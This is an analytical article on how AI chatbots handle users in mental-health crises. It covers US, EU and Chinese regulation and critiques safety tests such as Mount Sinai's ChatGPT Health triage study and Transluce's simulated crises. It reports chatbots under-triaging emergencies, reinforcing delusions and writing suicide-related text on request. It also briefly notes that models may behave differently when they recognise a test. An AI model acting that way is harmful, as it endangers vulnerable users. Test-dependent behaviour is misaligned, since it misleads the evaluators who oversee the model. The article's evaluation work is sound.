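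It is less clear whether the law covers ChatGPT. CalMatters (2025) lists it among the covered chatbots, but a California Legislature analysis contrasts general-use models such as ChatGPT with products marketed as companions. The final definition depends on what a chatbot can do and doesn't mention marketing, so a chatbot with memory that people use for emotional support seems likely to be covered.

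Anthropic appears to have taken the cautious view. Its protocol describes "evidence-based" methods and warns that the service may not suit minors, both of which echo the wording of SB 243. The protocol explains when the banner appears and which services the banner lists, but it describes detection only in Anthropic's consumer app. It gives no error rates, so readers can't tell how often the process works.

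From July 1, 2027, companies must also report every year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will publish data from the reports. Each report must include the number of crisis referrals the company issued in the previous calendar year and its protocols for responding to suicidal thoughts, but no personal information. The law also requires evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal thoughts, but doesn't specify any.

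The number of referrals is a poor measure of safety. In the earlier example of a million users, 1,500 of them at risk, a classifier with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity raises 11,410 flags. If the company removed nine-tenths of the false alarms, the count would drop to about 2,400, although the classifier would still catch the same people at risk. If the classifier instead began missing half of the people at risk, the count would fall only 6%, to about 10,700. An official comparing two companies by this number could easily mistake the better classifier for the worse one.

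An earlier version of SB 243 would have required regular audits by an independent third party and reports of how often a chatbot itself had brought up suicide, according to a California Legislature analysis. The final law includes neither requirement. It requires a company to "maintain" a protocol but doesn't set a standard for how well the protocol must work, so courts may have to decide whether one missed crisis counts as a violation if the company generally follows its protocol.

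California brought audits back for children on September 10, 2026, when the governor signed SB 1119, called Adam's Law after Adam Raine. Companies must either determine every user's age or apply the protections for minors to everyone (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). They must also assess risks before a release (Brinsa, 2026, *California Made Chatbot Safety Auditable*). In the August version of the bill, an outside auditor would assess the internal controls, processes and systems that a company needs to comply. Unless the auditor also tests the product, such an audit could show that a company keeps good records without showing whether its chatbot gives good replies.

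New York's law has the simplest penalty, at up to $15,000 a day. A year of violations would cost up to about $5.5 million, which could close a small company but would have little effect on OpenAI's finances. The law also requires companies to remind users that they are talking to an AI, at the start of a session and at least every three hours in a long one. California requires reminders every three hours only for users the company knows are minors.

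Utah's law is the most interesting for testers because it gives a company a legal defence against certain claims if the company writes a detailed safety policy, files it with the state and follows it. The law covers generative AI chatbots that a company presents as able to provide therapy or help with a mental health condition, or that a reasonable person would believe can do so. The policy must describe how licensed therapists take part in development, how the company tests the chatbot before release and regularly afterwards, how users can report harmful conversations, and how the company responds to an immediate danger. Testing should check that the chatbot poses no greater risk to a user than therapy with a licensed professional would, which is a demanding benchmark that no test described so far measures directly.

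### Between medical device and consumer product

In the United States, a company's legal duties depend heavily on what it says its product is for. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software whose maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Anthropic's protocol says that Claude "is not intended to diagnose or treat any medical condition". This statement is useful advice to users and also helps keep Claude outside device law. Yet a person with depression might have much the same conversation with Claude as with a chatbot sold as a treatment.

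| Type of system | Main American rules |
|---|---|
| General chatbot that gets health questions | Consumer law, and possibly the companion laws |
| Wellness app for emotional support | Consumer law, and Utah's law if people would take it for therapy |
| Chatbot sold to treat depression | Medical device law |
| Tool that advises clinicians | Often outside device law if the clinician can check the reasons for its advice |
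| Chatbot for legal questions | Consumer law and state rules on who may practise law |

The difference matters most after someone is hurt. A medical device maker generally has 30 days to notify the FDA after learning that its product may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. SB 243 has no such requirement, so the sister's email could lead to a federal report if the chatbot were a medical device, but might not be reported outside the company if it were a general chatbot.

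The FDA had not authorised any mental health device that used generative AI when its digital health advisers met on November 6, 2025. The agency asked them to consider a hypothetical chatbot that doctors would prescribe to adults with depression, then variations such as one sold without a prescription. The advisers discussed what evidence a maker should have before sale and what it should monitor afterwards. Their advice doesn't bind the agency, and the meeting dealt with products intended as treatment, so it did little to settle who should oversee the general chatbots that far more people use.

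The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer law, began an inquiry into AI companions and children in September 2025 (Fortune, 2025). It ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they test for harm before release and monitor for it afterwards. The companies had to answer, but such orders are for research and don't accuse anyone of breaking the law. The answers could give the FTC a rare chance to compare the companies' internal methods.

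California's AB 489 also bars developers from stating or implying that a licensed health care provider is behind an AI system's output, according to Epstein Becker Green. A tester can check this by asking the chatbot whether it is a doctor, first directly and then after twenty messages of role-play in which it is one.

### Europe and China

The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents, but the rules for models differ from those for products. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to track serious incidents and report them to the authorities without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice gives these developers 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report serious harm to physical or mental health. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million,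 whichever is higher.

The act also has stricter rules for high-risk systems, whose makers must monitor them after sale and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. A general chatbot doesn't become high-risk because people ask it about symptoms, but a chatbot sold as a treatment could. The rules were originally due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems and in August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027 and August 2028 respectively. The EU's separate rules for medical devices already require makers to report serious incidents, so the maker of a treatment chatbot would still have that duty during a delay.

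In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules on humanlike AI services that went much further than the American laws. If a user explicitly mentioned suicide or self-harm, a person would have to take over the conversation and contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. Services would also have to remind users to take a break after two hours, and those with at least a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users would need a safety assessment.

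A human takeover could save someone who ignores a banner, but it would be very hard to provide at scale. At OpenAI's estimated rate of 0.15% of users a week, a service with 100 million weekly users would need about 150,000 takeovers a week, not counting false alarms. The staff would also need training in crisis care.

### The case for and against heavier duties

Supporters of heavier duties point out that outsiders have found serious failures that companies had missed or not disclosed. Reporters found the errors in New York City's business chatbot, and testers found that ChatGPT's parental alerts had not arrived. A regulator could also notice patterns that no single company can see. If five companies each reported one strange death that looked like an accident, a regulator who read all five reports might recognize a common fault.

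Cost is the most frequent objection. According to a California Assembly analysis, a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce called SB 1119's requirements overly prescriptive and burdensome, and the American Innovators Network argued that startups would bear disproportionate costs. The argument about startups has some merit. A hypothetical $200,000 audit would cost $20 per user for an app with 10,000 users, but a small fraction of a cent per user for ChatGPT. But a person in crisis is no safer with a small company's chatbot, so fully exempting small companies would be hard to justify. A cheaper shared test that every company has to run would probably be better.

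A strict law can also take away a service that helps people. In 2025 the California legislature passed AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of encouraging self-harm or certain other harms. The governor vetoed it (California Legislature, *Governor's Veto*, 2025), concerned that it could lead to a total ban on these products for minors. His concern was reasonable even if the veto was also, as Lima-Strong (2025) describes it in *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff*, largely a win for technology groups, which had lobbied hard. As the rule of three shows, no amount of testing can prove that a chatbot is incapable of a harmful reply. A later bill on children's chatbots also drew criticism from the other side. According to a California Assembly analysis, the Children's Advocacy Institute argued that it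 didn't protect children enough.

Penalties can also make chatbots worse if they punish only one of two opposite errors. Under SB 243, a company risks a lawsuit when it fails to refer someone to a crisis service, but faces no penalty for showing a helpline to someone who mentioned a bad week. The legally safest choice is to show the helpline to almost everybody, but users would then learn to ignore it. A law could reduce this problem by also requiring companies to report their chatbots' rate of over-refusal.

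Liability can discourage a company from looking for problems. In a case over a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI has argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A company that monitors more closely will find that argument harder to make. Monitoring also brings its own legal risks. Two users filed a proposed class action over outside contractors' review of private chats, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*. A careful team needs written records of known faults, but those records can also help a plaintiff. Utah's approach deals with this better than California's, because documented testing in Utah protects a company as well as exposing it to liability. Companies may still write an impressive policy and do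 little else, so the value of the defence depends on how well the state checks whether they followed it.

The most useful addition would probably be a duty to report deaths and serious injuries for all chatbots, similar to the one for medical devices. It would cost little for a company with no incidents, and it wouldn't set rules for how a chatbot should reply. Reports would have to count as warnings, not admissions of fault, or companies would argue over every one. The main difficulty is that a company usually learns of a death only if someone tells it. A company could avoid the duty by making its reporting form hard to find, so the law would also have to require an easy way for people like the sister to make a report.

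## Finding out whether the tests predict what happens in use

A company can test a chatbot thousands of times and still learn little about how it treats its users. Utah's law rewards documented testing and California's will require audits, so regulators and courts increasingly have to judge whether that testing was any good. Four questions help:

1. Does the test measure what its makers say it measures?
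2. Does the system under test match the product people use?
3. Do people do better when they use a chatbot with a higher score?
4. Could an outsider repeat the test and get a similar result?

Suppose a company tests the message about the lost job by checking whether each reply contains a helpline number. A reply that gives the number and then supplies the dangerous fact would pass, so passing doesn't show that a reply is safe. If the company runs the test through an API, it also doesn't test the crisis banner. Even a better test wouldn't show whether the person phones anyone. If the company keeps its prompts and scoring guide private, outsiders can't check the result.

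### Mount Sinai's test of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a separate space in ChatGPT for health questions, on January 7, 2026. Two days later, researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York began testing it through the ordinary web interface. They published the results in Nature Medicine in February as *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026). Triage means deciding how urgently a patient needs care.

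The team wrote 30 medical scenarios, each in two versions. One gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as laboratory results. Each of these 60 cases had 16 variants, which changed the patient's race and sex and sometimes added a friend's opinion or an obstacle such as a lack of transport. That made 960 prompts. Each told ChatGPT Health to choose one of four levels of urgency. Three physicians had set the correct levels from clinical guidelines, with a kappa of 0.90. In half of the cases they accepted either of two neighbouring levels. These are the results for the other half:

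| Correct advice | Cases | Responses that gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 8 | 35.2% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 8 | 93.0% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 76.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 4 | 48.4% |

ChatGPT Health recommended a doctor's visit for most patients who could have stayed at home, but never sent them to an emergency department. The more serious error is under-triage, which means recommending less urgent care than the patient needs. It occurred in 33 of the 64 responses to emergencies (52%), the figure that made the headlines.

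The 52% comes from only two illnesses, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. The study's figures give these counts of under-triage:

| | With test results | Symptoms only |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

Responses to the same case were very similar, with a correlation of about 0.62 by these counts. By the formula for repeated prompts, the 64 responses carry about as much information as roughly six independent ones (64 ÷ (1 + 15 × 0.62)). With six independent responses, a measured rate of about half is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 12% to 88%.

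The team also tested four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, and found no under-triage in 128 responses. Adding these to the original 64 responses would lower the overall under-triage rate to 17%. The study is therefore only weak evidence about emergencies in general, though it is good evidence that ChatGPT Health mishandled this asthma case, where it noted a warning sign in the blood results and then explained it away.

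A remark from a friend or relative, for example that the problem was nothing serious, also affected the advice. In borderline cases, ChatGPT Health changed its recommendation 13.3% of the time with such a remark and 3.3% without one. The team found no significant effect of race or sex, but the margins of error were too wide to rule one out.

The crisis banner was unreliable. In one scenario, a patient described suicidal thoughts and had a method in mind. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the prompt gave only symptoms, but in none of the 16 when the prompt added normal laboratory results. The team then wrote five more scenarios about suicidal thoughts. Ten of the 14 total cases never produced the banner, across 160 responses.

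Ramaswamy and colleagues describe the pattern as inverted because the banner appeared in only one of the six cases in which the patient had a method in mind. But it appeared in three of the other eight, and with so few cases the difference could easily be due to chance. The evidence that the banner appeared inconsistently is much stronger than the evidence that the pattern was inverted. The reply could still address the danger when the banner was missing. In the first scenario, ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours whether or not the banner appeared. The physicians had accepted that level of urgency, so the failure was in the product around the model.

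### OpenAI's objection and a repeat of the test

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios." According to Medical Economics, the company also said that it had built the product for multi-turn conversations, had opened it to a limited number of users and was still improving it.

A reviewer of *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* raised a similar problem before publication, according to the peer review file. The reviewer doubted that patients would write such prompts and suggested letting the model answer in its own words. The researchers kept the fixed format because it let them isolate the effect of each change. They also argued that real patients leave out information, so ChatGPT Health was unlikely to do better with them.

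The researchers had released their cases, so others could check who was right. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues ran one version of each of the 60 cases on six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A language model rewrote the cases as a patient might put them, and a clinician checked the rewrites. The team also varied whether the tested models answered with a letter or in their own words. The table shows how often the models under-triaged the four emergency cases.

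| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Under-triage |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Letter, with the original instructions | 17% |
| Original | Own words | 35% |
| Patient's | Letter | 21% |
| Patient's | Own words | 50% |

Natural questions and answers made the results worse, though they should have improved them if the artificial format had been the only problem. But all the answers counted as under-triage in the last row fell in the 24–48 hour category, and the typical advice was to be seen the same day. For the diabetic patient who gave only symptoms, the models typically recommended checking glucose and ketones, being seen that day, and going to the emergency department if the readings were high. An automated grader had to reduce that plan to a single letter. Across all 60 cases, about 60% of the free answers made more urgent care conditional on information the patient had not yet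 given.

The effect can also go the other way. In an earlier experiment with a different asthma case, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 answers when it had to choose a letter, and in all 25 when it could write freely. A result that depends this much on the answer format can't be used as an error rate for patients.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested models through an API rather than ChatGPT Health, so they didn't show that the product was safer than the first study reported. ChatGPT Health had under-triaged one of the four matching prompts. The clinician who checked the grading disagreed that the asthma patient clearly needed an emergency department, so the correct answer for that case is debatable. The most useful next test would script the patient's replies, so a model could ask about glucose or breathing and get an answer before giving its final advice.

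Newer models may do better, although later tests used different cases. In November 2026, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reported under-triage in 4 of 50 high-risk responses about breathing problems for ChatGPT-5.5, 8 for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 11 for Grok 4.1. Users can't rely on a chatbot's stated confidence to spot its mistakes. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), all 23 responses that under-triaged a psychiatric emergency came with a high confidence rating.

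The version that Mount Sinai tested ran on GPT-5 mini, a small model. When OpenAI launched the health feature to US users in July, free accounts got GPT-5.5 Instant and paid accounts got GPT-5.6 Sol, according to CBINEWS's *OpenAI推出ChatGPT健康功能，次日即被诉要求下架* (2026). The 52% therefore applies only to an early product over three days in January. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* reports that the team planned to keep evaluating updated versions.

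### Transluce's simulated crises

Transluce published a much larger evaluation on August 31, 2026. In it, 157 simulated users in suicidal crisis, psychosis or mania talked to 77 variants of models from eight developers, released between May 2024 and July 2026. The evaluation produced more than 50,000 conversations and over a million messages, or about 20 per conversation. If every user was paired with every variant, each pair had about four conversations. The simulated users covered far more situations than Mount Sinai's four emergency cases, but the conversations were still based on only 157 users' problems, many of them chosen as difficult edge cases.

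Automated graders scored each conversation for 14 behaviors, which Transluce defined with more than 30 clinical experts from organisations such as Crisis Text Line and Harvard Medical School. Seven of the behaviors have a well-understood effect on people in crisis. The other seven, which Transluce identified during the work, are more exploratory, so a high rate of one of them may or may not mean that users come to harm.

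The newest models did much better than older ones. They reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. They almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they more often helped users reach human support. Developers had removed the older models from their consumer apps, so Transluce could test them only through an API. People who used those apps in 2024 or 2025 may have had different experiences, but the improvement is still too large to dismiss. It also matters which new model a person uses, because the rates varied widely among them.

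Models had more trouble when a user presented the situation as a task. Suppose the person who lost their job says they feel like a burden, then asks for a short story about someone in the same position who writes a farewell letter. Transluce found that recent models often still write such material even when details suggest that the story is about the user. Axios reports that a model may urge the user to seek support and supply the text in the same reply.

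Transluce scores the behaviors separately, so its results show both parts of such a reply. It is harder to say how a model should respond to requests for creative writing about suicide. Novelists write about it, and some people write to cope with grief, so refusing every request would be over-refusal. Transluce treats creative writing as a grey area, so its rate is better evidence of what models do than of how much harm they cause.

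### What Transluce's access bought

Most outside testers guess how people in crisis write to chatbots. *AI safety gaps* (Fried and Mills, 2026) describes how OpenAI and Anthropic scanned a week of their users' chats for Transluce and sent it anonymised patterns, but not the conversations. Transluce used these patterns, along with human labelling and automated checks, to assess its simulated users and graders.

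OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind gave Transluce special access to compare their consumer apps with their APIs. Transluce found that, apart from the banners that point to crisis services, models were not generally safer in the apps. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's September figures, in which Claude Fable 5.1 handled conversations about suicide and self-harm far better on Claude.ai than through the API. Anthropic's test covered one subject and required appropriate behavior throughout a conversation, while Transluce measured 14 behaviors in several companies' models. A system prompt could make Claude much better at asking about suicidal thoughts without making apps safer in general.

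Transluce's finding is mildly reassuring for studies that used only APIs, such as SIM-VAIL. But a developer that builds on someone else's model shouldn't rely on it, because an average across behaviors can hide a large difference in the behavior that matters most for its users.

The access also made Transluce partly dependent on the companies. The companies searched their own records and summarised the results, and Transluce couldn't read the chats to check the patterns they reported. A company that disliked the findings could refuse to help next time. Staff also move between these organisations. In an appeal for donations, Transluce mentions research scientists from Google DeepMind on its team and a head of governance who used to lead the US government's centre for AI standards.

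Transluce deals with this by disclosing more than most evaluators do. It published a template of the legal agreements it signed with the three companies, so readers can look for clauses on, for example, who may review a report before publication. It also filled in a disclosure under AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, describing how the conditions of the work might affect its independence, access and transparency. These documents help readers judge how independent Transluce was, though they don't make it independent.

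Outsiders can repeat much of the work because Transluce released the transcripts, the simulated users, the scoring guides and more than a million grading results. A sceptical clinician could regrade 200 conversations in a few days, and a university could run the same simulated users on a new model. But outsiders would need the companies' permission to repeat the comparison of apps and APIs. Transluce told Axios that it would also release its evaluation tools by the end of the year.

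### Anthropic's advice applied to a perfect score

In August 2026, Anthropic announced $5 million in grants for independent research on how AI affects users' wellbeing and published advice for applicants. The advice, *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation*, lists 14 qualities of a good test and seven common faults. Anthropic asks researchers to define exactly what counts as a pass, to measure both harmful compliance and over-refusal, and to report results by severity. Graders should agree with human experts, and researchers should publish the level of agreement. Preferably, the grader shouldn't be the model under test or a related model. Tests of a consumer chatbot shouldn't run through an API. As a rough guide, Anthropic suggests at least 1,000 different items for simple tests of single messages and 100 for complex conversations.

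These criteria are easy to apply to a published result. October, a mental health company, tested its chatbot Luna in September to see whether it recognises possible delusions without reinforcing them. The company's *Mental Health Concern Recognition* (2026) reports that Luna passed all 100 cases.

| Anthropic's advice | October's test |
|---|---|
| Define what the test measures | Met: recognising possible delusions or other signs of psychosis without reinforcing the belief |
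| Test the product people use | Partly met: Luna's own configuration, but without the full live chat workflow |
| Avoid related models as graders | Not met: the grader came from the same family as Luna's model |
| Use enough different cases | Enough for complex conversations, a tenth of the number suggested for single messages |
| Avoid saturation | Not met: the average score was 7.99 out of 8 |

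Even if the cases resemble those of Luna's users and the grader made no mistakes, 100 passes still leave a possible failure rate of up to 3%. The 100 replies together lost about one of 800 points, so October's engineers can learn almost nothing from the score about what to improve. October states that the result applies only to the tested scenarios and configuration, which is more careful than a general claim of safety.

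Some of Anthropic's own tests of whole conversations apparently used only about 50 conversations, half the suggested minimum. The advice to match graders to human experts assumes that the experts agree. The three psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study disagreed most about the riskiest subjects. When the researchers later polled more than 100 psychiatrists at a professional meeting, the psychiatrists' ratings of safety, empathy and correctness were almost evenly split, according to Stanford HAI's *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* (2026).

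A more important gap is that none of the list's 14 points requires researchers to check whether users of a higher-scoring chatbot end up better off. The points cover only definition, realism and repeatability.

### Scores that stop being informative

Saturation can hide improvements that matter to users. Suppose one chatbot passes 98% of test conversations and another passes 99%. The second fails half as often, but a team would need about 2,300 conversations with each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a difference between 70% and 80% would take only about 290 with each. A saturated test is still useful for catching a sudden drop, say to 90%, but it can't show which of two good products is safer.

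Harder questions solve the problem for a while, but they also tend to be stranger, such as one where a user communicates danger only through a private code. Progress on them may do little for the many people with ordinary problems, so a testing team needs a stable set of common cases as well as a hard set that it renews.

Scores can also rise because developers tune their models to the test. A developer might copy public questions into the training data, or collect them by accident from websites that discuss them. More often, perhaps, engineers try one change after another and keep those that raise the score. HealthBench and MentalHealthBench are public, and OpenAI built both while developing the models it tests on them. A gain on its own test is weaker evidence than the same gain on a test its engineers had never seen, even if the company didn't cheat.

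Keeping some test questions private can reveal when a chatbot scores well because it has seen the questions before. Suppose it scores 95% on the public half and 82% on an equally difficult private half. The 13-point gap suggests that familiarity with the public questions raised its score. DistressBench keeps half of its conversations private, so it could support this comparison.

Outsiders can't rerun a test if its questions are kept private. According to UK AISI's summary, the Canadian AI Safety Institute favours maximum transparency about aims and methods but would withhold some sensitive datasets, partly to keep them out of training data. Transluce released its simulated users and scoring guides, so future models may do well on them because they have trained on them. A reasonable compromise is to publish each set of cases after using it and write a new one for the next round.

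Earlier research cited by Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. An exam-style prompt that requires a letter as the answer and doesn't let the model ask questions is probably easy to recognise.

### From a score to someone's health

A chatbot's test score can matter for health only if it predicts how the chatbot replies in live use, those replies change what people do, and what people do changes their health. The evidence for each step is weaker than for the one before.

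OpenAI has published one comparison of test scores with live replies. Its October 2025 tests got the direction of change right on all three subjects but overstated the improvement on two. *Toward a public science of model behavior* describes a more direct method, in which OpenAI takes the context of real, de-identified conversations and has a model write new replies. A company could use this method to predict a failure rate before each release, measure the actual rate afterwards and publish both. After ten releases, readers could use the record to judge how much to trust the next prediction.

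The Oxford study of lay users suggests that a model's test results may not predict what people do with its help, since participants using the models did far worse than the models did alone. The Ash audit checked whether people in danger received crisis resources, but not whether they used them. A company could measure some of this fairly easily by counting how many people open a helpline link, or by asking those who agree to a follow-up whether they contacted anyone.

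Almost no evidence links test scores to users' health. SmarterArticles discusses a widely quoted figure that only 16% of chatbot interventions based on language models have been rigorously tested for clinical efficacy. Whatever the figure's exact basis, researchers can't compare a product's scores with health outcomes that nobody has measured.

Researchers would also need to compare many products. With six chatbots, the correlation between test score and users' health would have to be about 0.81 to meet the usual standard for ruling out chance. With 20 chatbots, 0.44 would be enough. Even then, users' health might differ because the chatbots attract different people. A company could avoid that problem by randomly assigning consenting users to one of two acceptable versions with different test scores, then asking them a month later about their sleep, mood and contact with other people.

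Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) took another approach, building DelusionEval from real transcripts of people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Models respond with the earlier conversation as context. The test cases therefore resemble conversations that went wrong for someone, but they don't show which replies caused the harm, because other people may have received similar replies and been fine. To identify those replies, researchers would also need transcripts from people who talked about the same things and came to no harm, and few of them have a reason to submit theirs.

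### Who should do the testing

Companies have practical advantages as testers because they can test a product before anyone uses it, rerun the test after every change, and compare the results with real conversations. OpenAI could also find out why adding laboratory results made the banner disappear, while Mount Sinai's researchers could only observe that it did.

But a company also chooses what to measure and what to publish. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* quotes Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the nonprofit Humane Intelligence, criticising the practice in which "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". In June 2026, for example, OpenAI announced that the free version of ChatGPT now performed about as well as its frontier models on the company's own health evaluations (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses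 To Free ChatGPT*). That may well be true, and it would be good news for people who can't pay, but an independent test would make the claim much more convincing.

Outsiders can also ask questions that a company has little reason to ask. Developers mostly test whether a new version is better than the old one. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* asks whether teenagers should use chatbots for mental health support at all, and concludes that they shouldn't. It argues that competent help with homework leads teenagers and parents to assume the mental health advice is equally reliable.

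Outside tests also have weaknesses. They often come out after the product has changed, and striking failures attract more attention than successes. Mount Sinai's 52% figure became much better known than the finding of no under-triage in 128 responses to textbook emergencies. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* warns that many evaluators are small and could become financially dependent on the companies they assess. Anthropic's grants carry some of that risk, since a researcher who hopes for a second grant may hesitate to publish a harsh result about Claude.

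A Florida pastor suing OpenAI over medical advice has asked the court to halt ChatGPT's health feature until an independent audit verifies its safety, CBINEWS reports. If the court agreed, it would have to decide which failure rates are acceptable for which illnesses.

It would probably be best for companies to run the full set of tests before release and for outsiders to check part of the work. An outside team could write some of the test cases, regrade a random sample of the company's transcripts and test the finished app from ordinary accounts. A common fund could pay for this, so that no evaluator's income depended on pleasing one company. Published contracts could guarantee the team access even after a bad report. The team would need new cases for each release, because a company could train its next model on any case it had already seen.
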